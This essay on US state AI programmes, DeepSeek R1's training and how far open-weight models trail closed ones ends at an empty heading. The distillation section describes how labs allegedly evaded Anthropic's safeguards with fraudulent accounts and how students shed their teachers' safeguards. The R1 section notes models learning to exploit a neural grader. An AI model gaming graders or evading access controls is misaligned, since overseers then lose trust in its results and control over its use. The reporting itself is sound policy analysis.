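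The second deadline, on 24 November, was for a report to the president on the platform's condition, its users and its scientific results. The order does not require the department to publish this report. That day, the Department of Energy published a *FACT SHEET* (2026), whose headline figures are 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, one new supercomputer and 33 national challenges, up from 26. These figures measure activity, but a programme that aims to double scientific productivity also needs to measure productivity. IFP had urged the department to choose fewer goals and quantify them.

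#### The classified side

Seven of the original 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. AI is meant to search old records, some on paper or film, of weapons tests and classified experiments for clues to how ageing warheads behave. It is also meant to help schedule and steer experiments on mock weapon materials, speed up the transfer of designs to production, trace the origin of radioactive material and look for signs of smuggling in satellite images. Nobody involved has proposed letting AI decide to launch a weapon.

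NNSA's part in Genesis includes classified AI development and "advanced model capabilities", according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). The department has designed the platform to run in open, restricted and classified environments. NNSA also plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips (NNSA, 2026). The administration asked for $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027, but that covers the whole nuclear weapons complex, and the request does not specify how much would go to training models. Agencies already run company models on classified networks, so classified work doesn't require the state to train its own.

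The order covers security in detail but includes little on the safety of the models themselves. It requires the department to vet users, protect data and follow classification rules, but it sets no tests for dangerous capabilities and does not list accidents or misuse among the topics for the annual report. The Lawrence Livermore slides partly fill this gap by recommending that agents get more freedom only as evidence of their reliability builds up, and that each serious run be recorded, including the agent's plans, tool use and any human intervention. They also recommend that an agent controlling physical equipment have only the permissions it needs, independent monitoring and an emergency stop. These controls are sensible, but they are recommendations from a working meeting, and the people running the experiments would apply them.

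### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state AGI project in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that once officials understood that AI could decide military power, they would not leave it to start-ups whose model weights a foreign intelligence service could steal. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts or work under contract, much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, and the core researchers to move to a secure site.

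Aschenbrenner argued for the project partly on safety grounds. He thought a secure lead over China would let it spend some months making its systems controllable before going further. He also preferred to give such power to an elected government with a chain of command rather than to a company's chief executive. The dates he gave have not yet arrived. Genesis resembles his project in its laboratories and partnerships, but the companies still own the frontier models and decide what to train next.

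The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give AI supplies its highest priority rating. Both the commission and Aschenbrenner wanted the US to reach AGI first, but Aschenbrenner also wanted to use the lead to slow down, and a pause would be hard to justify in a programme that Congress had funded to win a race.

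### Could one project slow down and protect its weights?

A single project would end the competition between American companies, which pushes them to release models early, but not the competition with China. If the leading models are only a few months ahead, as Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models suggests, a longer pause would lose that lead unless the others also paused. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argue that a central project might make the race with China worse, because a large state programme looks more threatening than several companies.

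A central authority can order a pause more easily than several rivals can agree on one, but it also develops its own reasons to continue. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb had justified it, but the scientists kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested their bomb in July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no significant bomb programme, is the only scientist known to have quit on grounds of conscience.

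The argument from security is better. A government can vet staff, isolate networks and use its intelligence services against thieves, and fewer sites are easier to guard. Companies can't do all of this on their own. But the Manhattan Project had guards, secret towns and strict limits on what each worker knew, and two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still passed its most important design to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied the American one. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it.

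Hadshar and Davidson also doubted that centralising would clearly improve security, because a single project would be a more attractive target. Governments could instead help several companies meet a common security standard. This would provide many of the same protections without a merger, though more sites and staff would create more opportunities for theft.

### Who would check the project?

Hadshar and Davidson objected mainly that a single project would concentrate power, and tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. As long as several companies have similar models, none can easily use its own to dominate the others. Customers can switch, researchers can change employers and outsiders can compare what the companies claim. A single project would remove these checks. If it were also secret, the government would be developer, user and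 regulator at once.

Supporters of a state project can reply that a company's founder may face fewer checks than a president, who answers to voters, courts and a legislature that controls spending. This argument works for Genesis, because its budget is public and the House could refuse to fund its expansion. It works less well for secret programmes. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about a vast plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and Truman agreed. He didn't learn the details of the atomic project until after he became president in April 1945. Congress could still legally control the money, but almost none of its members knew what they were funding.

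Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asked which safety features a centralised project should have. Truman's experience suggests at least that someone outside the project must have clearance to see all of it, authority to stop it and a duty to report to the legislature. The people who test the models should not depend on the project's director for their jobs, and no one person should be able to copy the weights or change the model's instructions. A government could adopt such rules easily before it had a frontier model. Once a crisis had started, the director would have a strong argument for postponing them.

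### Ownership without a state laboratory

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, proposed an alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would continue to develop AGI under a host government's laws and would sell shares to people and governments around the world. Foreign states would then have a financial interest in the project's success and less reason to race against it. Bostrom did not present the model as ideal. Its main attraction is that it relies on existing company law and stock markets, whereas an international agency would take years to negotiate.

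Shares spread the profits much better than they spread control. A foreign shareholder could not stop the host government from taking over the company in an emergency, and poor countries could afford few shares. The plan also does little to reduce secrecy, because investors normally learn about a company's finances, not the abilities of its unreleased models.

In 2026 the dispute over ownership entered mainstream politics. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in AI companies, and Ackerman argued for nationalisation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposed such plans.

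With half the shares, the public would receive half of any dividends and, depending on the voting rules, might be able to block decisions, but the company would still hold the weights and run the model. Nationalisation could give the state control of the weights, the training plans and access, but the state would also have to replace the money that private investors now provide. Either way, the government would profit from a business it regulates. This would give it a reason to tolerate risky releases, so public ownership would make independent testing more necessary.

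### What a secret programme would leave visible

No public evidence shows that any government has secretly trained a frontier model. But governments have kept important technical advances secret before. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the next year. Academics in the United States independently published equivalent ideas from 1976 on, and these became the basis of secure communication on the internet. Britain disclosed its earlier discovery only in December 1997.

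For more than two decades, anyone who judged by public evidence would have wrongly concluded that the academics were first. GCHQ could keep the secret because the discovery needed only a few mathematicians and no unusual equipment, and a satellite would have seen nothing. An improvement in training methods could stay secret in the same way, but training a large model is harder to hide because it takes chips and electricity.

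A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill, would need roughly 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. This assumes that each chip works at 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and so performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts. The US National Security Agency's publicly known data centre in Utah reportedly has a capacity of 65 megawatts, so it could accommodate a run of this size.

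If the final training run accounts for a tenth of a research programme's computing, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the whole programme would need 10²⁷ operations. Completing them in a year would take about 80,000 H100s, costing around $2.4 billion at $30,000 each, and some 110 megawatts. A government could divide the chips among several sites or rent them through contractors. Matching all of OpenAI's computing capacity would take 1.7 million H100s, which would draw more than 2 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Utilities, chip suppliers, builders and satellite companies would all notice a project of that size.

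The United States publishes little more than the total of its intelligence spending, about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. An agency could hide a programme costing $2 billion or $3 billion within that total. Hiding a compute budget like OpenAI's, roughly $50 billion a year, would require cutting nearly half of other intelligence spending or finding the money in another department.

Hiring may be the most sensitive sign of a secret project, because relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and their colleagues would notice if dozens of them left for jobs they couldn't discuss. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. That inference is weaker today, because companies keep much of their research secret and a scientist who stops publishing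 may have joined one of them.

Each sign can also have an explanation unrelated to AGI. Truman could see that the plant in Washington state was enormous, but not what it was for. A hall full of chips might be processing intercepted messages or simulating weapons. An overseer who found the building would still need to learn what was running inside.

The lack of public evidence is therefore strong evidence against a secret American programme as large as OpenAI's, and weak evidence against one a twentieth of that size. This evidence becomes weaker as the compute needed for a frontier model falls, and it is also weaker for China, where journalists and legislators have less freedom to ask about budgets and construction. A secret programme could also fine-tune a company's model or an open-weight one instead of pretraining its own, and the few hundred chips it would use could go unnoticed in an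 ordinary government server room.

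## 2025 and 2026: how open-weight developers kept up with closed companies

The open-weight models that governments and others could fine-tune became much stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers and can check its work or try another approach along the way. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but had kept its training method and full reasoning secret. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI, and anyone could download it.

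### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first tried to teach V3-Base, a model it had pretrained in 2024, to reason without any human examples of reasoning. The company gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and, separately, for laying out its response in the required format, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

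For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared them with one another. If answer *i* earned the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" was:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how much one update could change the model. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, replaces that model with the group average, which saves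 memory and computation.

During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, it reached 86.7%, well above the average contestant. As training went on, its reasoning also became longer, and it went back over earlier steps more often.

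R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same passage and was weak at ordinary writing. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions produced by an intermediate version, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% in the competition, barely higher than R1-Zero, but followed instructions much better. It couldn't use tools such as a search engine. It was also not much better than V3 at software engineering, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on those tasks, which take a long time to check.

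Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. They rated it higher when R1 was used with a separate risk-control system, but people who download the weights can leave that system out.

### What R1 cost

Newspapers often gave R1's cost as less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the underlying model, which took 2.788 million hours to train on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000.

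The number of GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million from the model's size and the amount of training text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better than V3. DeepSeek had therefore cut the computing time needed to train a model of this quality by about a factor of ten in less than a year.

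The $5.6 million covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, data, earlier research and trial runs. If the final run made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at three other companies, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. Buying the 2,048 chips instead of renting them would have cost about $60 million, at $30,000 each. That is still cheap for a near-frontier model, but many comparisons at the time were between the cost of one DeepSeek run and American companies' whole budgets.

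Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, apparently because the low figure led investors to expect that AI companies would need fewer chips. That expectation didn't last, and spending on chips kept rising. R1's more lasting effect was to weaken the idea that a closed company could keep a new method to itself for years. It also showed that restrictions on chip exports had not prevented a Chinese company from coming close to the frontier.

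R1 was less useful than its test scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 couldn't use tools, which made it a poor basis for the software agents that companies were about to start selling.

### From R1 to Kimi K3

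Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, worked on that weakness in Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion weights published in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large system for generating practice tasks that require tools, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. It also explains a change to the training procedure that let Moonshot process 15.5 trillion tokens without a "loss spike", a sudden jump in the model's errors that can ruin weeks of expensive computation.

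A year later, on 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and works with text, images and video. It ranked fourth on a widely used index of general ability and first on a leaderboard for building websites. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* describes its overall performance as slightly behind that of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, followed with GLM 5.3 by late August.

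Cloutier and colleagues judge that these two models can do many of the same programming and agent tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the group's own tests. They still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. The length of the remaining gap therefore depends a good deal on how one measures it.

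American companies published strong models too, but less regularly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion weights and a permissive licence. Before publishing it, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published Inkling the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Inkling has 975 billion weights, about a third as many as Kimi K3.

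### What lets a follower stay close

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory finds a promising new direction, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did, repeat it and close the gap, until the next jump. In their account, closed companies started each of the three periods so far: early chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

Repeating a result takes less work than finding it, even when the first developer explains nothing. Once o1 was on sale, every laboratory knew that training a model to reason at length would work, so it could stop using compute on less promising ideas. After DeepSeek published R1's recipe, a follower could also copy the reward rules and settings, and avoid mistakes that DeepSeek had already made. For instance, Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to grade reasoning, because in long training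 runs the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's errors.

Efficient designs lower costs further. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In this "mixture of experts" design, each layer contains many small sub-networks, and the model selects a few for each token. DeepSeek also compressed the information V3 stores about earlier text and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Kimi K3 uses experts even more sparingly, activating 16 of 896 selectable experts plus two that are always on, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation, which would let the company match the earlier model with 40% of the computation.

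Better methods do not remove the need for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been a problem for his company but that bans on advanced chips were. A closed company with 20 times as many chips can apply a published improvement to a much larger training run, and can run more of the experiments that lead to the next large improvement. A follower with few chips can stay close as long as the leaders' new ideas take little computing power to reproduce, which may not always be the case.

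### The distillation allegations

A developer can also catch up by training on a leading model's answers. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek respond to the suspicion that they did this with OpenAI's models. They say that V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. Their explanation is plausible, since such text is common online, but it covers only DeepSeek's early models.

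In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was still copying American models and that accounts linked to its employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions. Press reports of the memo gave no count of accounts or queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published the same month, alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

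The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are far larger:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
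| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a service that resells access to American models. It further alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and that some contained confidential company data. If this is true, some customers of these open-weight developers were using a closed model without knowing it.

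DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the February allegations. Outsiders can't check the numbers, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for chip export controls, which it argues the allegations justify. But it did explain how it identified the companies, for example by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it reported that other firms had seen the same actors on their systems. The general claim of large-scale copying is credible, but the exact counts and the attribution of each campaign depend mainly on Anthropic's own account.

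People also disagree about how wrong the practice is. Fortune (2026) reported that the line between theft and standard industry practice is blurred. Closed companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academic researchers have built on the outputs of commercial models. AI companies, including Anthropic, have also trained on books and websites without asking the authors. But Anthropic says the resellers used fake identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud even if distillation itself were acceptable.

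#### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic already tried to detect suspicious accounts, blocked requests that looked like harvesting and asked some users to prove their identity. It also shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful as training material than the full text. In October it announced further measures to make the hidden reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that these measures cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99%. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and put the rate of false alarms below 0.1%.

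Even such a cut may not be enough. If it applied evenly to a campaign of Alibaba's size, between 1.5 million and 15 million useful exchanges would remain, and researchers have trained strong student models on as few as 1,000 examples. Anthropic can measure only the copying it detects, and its figures can't include conversations that resellers recorded earlier. One company's defences also do little unless its competitors have similar ones, because a copier can switch to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3, it gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards were too strong, and switched to another American company's leading model.

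### How much of the gap distillation closes

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much distillation contributed to their models. Researcher Nathan Lambert made this the central question of *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, after the February allegations. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. It also reports that its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This shows that distillation can work at that scale, but not how much the Chinese companies gained.

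The volume is large enough to matter. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 805,000 examples, and Anthropic attributes nearly 190 times as many exchanges to Alibaba. However, an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Some of the companies used Claude to grade answers, clean data or write software for their own research, and they probably discarded many of the other exchanges. A company may also collect data in case it proves useful, then find that it adds little to its model's abilities.

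R1-Zero is the best evidence that distillation isn't essential. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions during reinforcement learning, yet it learned to solve difficult problems. However, the training data for its base model, V3-Base, included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is some evidence that distillation does matter. Epoch AI ranks it first among open-weight models in cybersecurity, the field in which Anthropic says Z.ai had copied American models. But Z.ai had also written its own practice problems, which may explain the model's performance.

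To settle the question, a company would have to train the same model with and without the harvested data and publish the comparison. None of the accused companies has an obvious reason to do so. The October defences may provide a rougher test. If distillation was important, and the defences work and other closed companies adopt them, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers probably rely more on their own research, though they might also have found another source of data.

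Through distillation, a student model can acquire a teacher model's skills without its safeguards. The filters and customer checks stay on the servers of the company that runs the teacher, and the training data may not include the teacher's refusals. The student's developer therefore has to build its own protections. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can use skills that the teacher's company had restricted.

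### Why firms publish costly models

Publishing a model's weights is a cheap way for a company with little brand recognition abroad to advertise. According to Chen in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, Moonshot released Kimi K2 partly to regain attention in a market where DeepSeek had become famous. Open weights also let foreign customers who wouldn't send confidential data to China run a Chinese model on their own machines or through an American host.

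Publishing a model's weights does not end the developer's own sales, because very few customers can run the largest models themselves. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen H100s could barely hold it and would need more memory to run it. Most users will pay someone else to do so, and Moonshot, its developer, is an obvious choice. Moonshot began selling access on the day it announced the model and published the weights 11 days later. It also worked with hosting companies in advance so they could offer the model soon afterwards.

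Companies that host open models for customers earn much of the money from them. Fireworks, an American host, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The model's developer receives nothing from this unless the licence or a contract requires payment. Competition among hosts also keeps prices down. In July 2026 a typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest cost about 90% less.

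Publishing also helps with recruitment. Liang said in 2024 that it earns a company respect and attracts talented people. The R1 paper credits contributors by name for what they invented, such as Junxiao Song for proposing GRPO. Researchers at companies that keep their methods secret can't easily show such work to colleagues or future employers.

The Chinese state encourages the practice. The national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for support for open-source AI, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted Kimi K3 before its weights were available. If Chinese models become the standard base for other countries' products, China gains influence, and its companies gain customers who are harder for Washington to cut off. But official praise is weaker than an order or a subsidy, and the commercial motives would be enough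 to explain most of these releases.

Developers that release open-weight models still need money to train them. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's early models. Alibaba can draw on its online shops and its cloud business, which earns money when customers run its Qwen models on its servers. Moonshot and Thinking Machines spend their investors' money, and Z.ai has sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI paid for gpt-oss with revenue from its closed products and the investment they attract. Few of these arrangements guarantee that the next model will be free. Investors who tolerate losses while a company builds its reputation will eventually want some of the income that now goes to companies that host its models.

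Some companies now withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba publishes many versions of Qwen, but it offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, only as a service. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has always kept its main Doubao models closed. Meta has changed the most. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025, and that July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, without the weights, though it said it hoped to publish later versions. Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish their flagship models through the summer of 2026. They have less to lose by publishing than Meta or Alibaba, because their models are slightly weaker than those of closed companies and open weights are what set them apart.

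### How far the open route depends on the closed one

Open-weight developers depend on closed companies most for ideas about what to build. Closed companies paid to discover that larger chatbots, long reasoning and software agents were worth building, and open-weight developers could then concentrate on what had worked. They depend less on closed companies for technique. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed important methods themselves and published them, so closed companies can use them too. It is unknown how much open-weight developers depend on closed models' outputs, but judging by Anthropic's numbers, several companies seem to have thought those outputs worth a great deal of effort to obtain.

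Open-weight developers also depend to some extent on closed companies' profits. Cheap open-weight models push down the prices of closed ones, and if that left closed companies with too little profit to pay for new research, open-weight developers would have fewer advances to follow. In 2026 this was still a distant prospect, since Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly despite the competition.

A pause that applied only to the closed companies would slow open-weight developers but not stop them. They would have to pay for more failed experiments and would lose whatever they now gain from distillation, but they would still have their chips, their staff and a training method that needs only hard problems with answers a computer can check.

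## How far open models trail closed ones: estimates from 2024 to December 2026

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two months to more than a year. Researchers mostly agree on what a lag is, but they use different tests, different dates and different rules for deciding when two models are equal.

### The lag formula

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model on date D, and the model scores S on a test. If T is the date on which a closed model first scored at least S, then:

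lag = D − T

Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis combines models' results on several difficult benchmarks (standard tests). The first closed model to score at least 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the lag as 103 days, or 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

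Fable 5's nine-point lead does not affect the 3.4-month lag, because T depends only on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level. Anthropic had released Fable 5 a week before GLM-5.2. When a closed company makes a large jump shortly before an open release, open-weight developers have much further to go, but the measured lag stays small.

Researchers can also start from a closed model and count the time until an open one matches it, which can give a very different number. In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about a year. TIME reported that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind. Both figures can be right because the Llama model surpassed the first GPT-4, reaching a level that closed models had reached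 only ten weeks before.

The faster models improve, the larger the difference in ability that a given lag represents. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the research group METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models improved twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

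The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind the closed models. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka calculated both figures from another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

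### Epoch AI's estimates and the direction of the trend

After 2024, Epoch AI based its general estimates on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For its October 2025 estimate, it plotted the best closed model's score and the best open-weight model's score over time, then averaged the horizontal distance, or time lag, between the two lines. The result was 3.5 months, which it reported as about three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if its score was statistically tied with the closed model's, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as level with GPT-4, which scored 126.

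At least part of the fall from a year to three months must come from the change of method rather than from open models catching up, because the later average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes most of the period that the 2024 estimate described. The lag also varied a lot during this time. On the same index, the largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

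In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model had trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

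This rule favors open-weight models because it requires only a plausible tie. If Epoch AI had required a higher score, the estimate would have been six months. The choice of rule therefore makes a bigger difference than the increase from three months to four, which is well within the 2025 estimate's margin of error.

Other researchers disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't take this forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's figure on 3 December was 93 days.

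The early part of a long trend line is especially unreliable. Models from 2023 score very low on a test hard enough to separate those of 2026, and their ranking may be partly chance. Tests from 2023, meanwhile, are too easy for the newest models. Cloutier and colleagues therefore argue against judging the whole history by a single set of benchmarks.

### Leaked and practised test questions

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several thresholds about 4.3 months after an early version of OpenAI's o1. The analysis dates each of its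 roughly 110 intervals to the open release. On both public and private tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Open-weight models may do better on public tests because the questions, and sometimes the answers, have leaked into their training data. Their developers may also train them on very similar problems, which raises test scores more than general ability. The same can happen with closed models, but their developers get more feedback from paying customers and depend less on test scores for attention.

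The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found the same pattern in a single model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real problems in software projects, while GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 36 points instead of 6. The two tests involve different work, which may explain some of the change. But the PortBench results did not support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was about as good at programming as Anthropic's newest Opus models, since Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

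Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the developer's service and run open-weight models through other hosting companies, where faulty settings can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. A developer may also have access to a private test, as OpenAI did to part of one mathematics benchmark in the 17-benchmark analysis.

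Open models probably trail closed ones by more than public scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

### Which skill to measure

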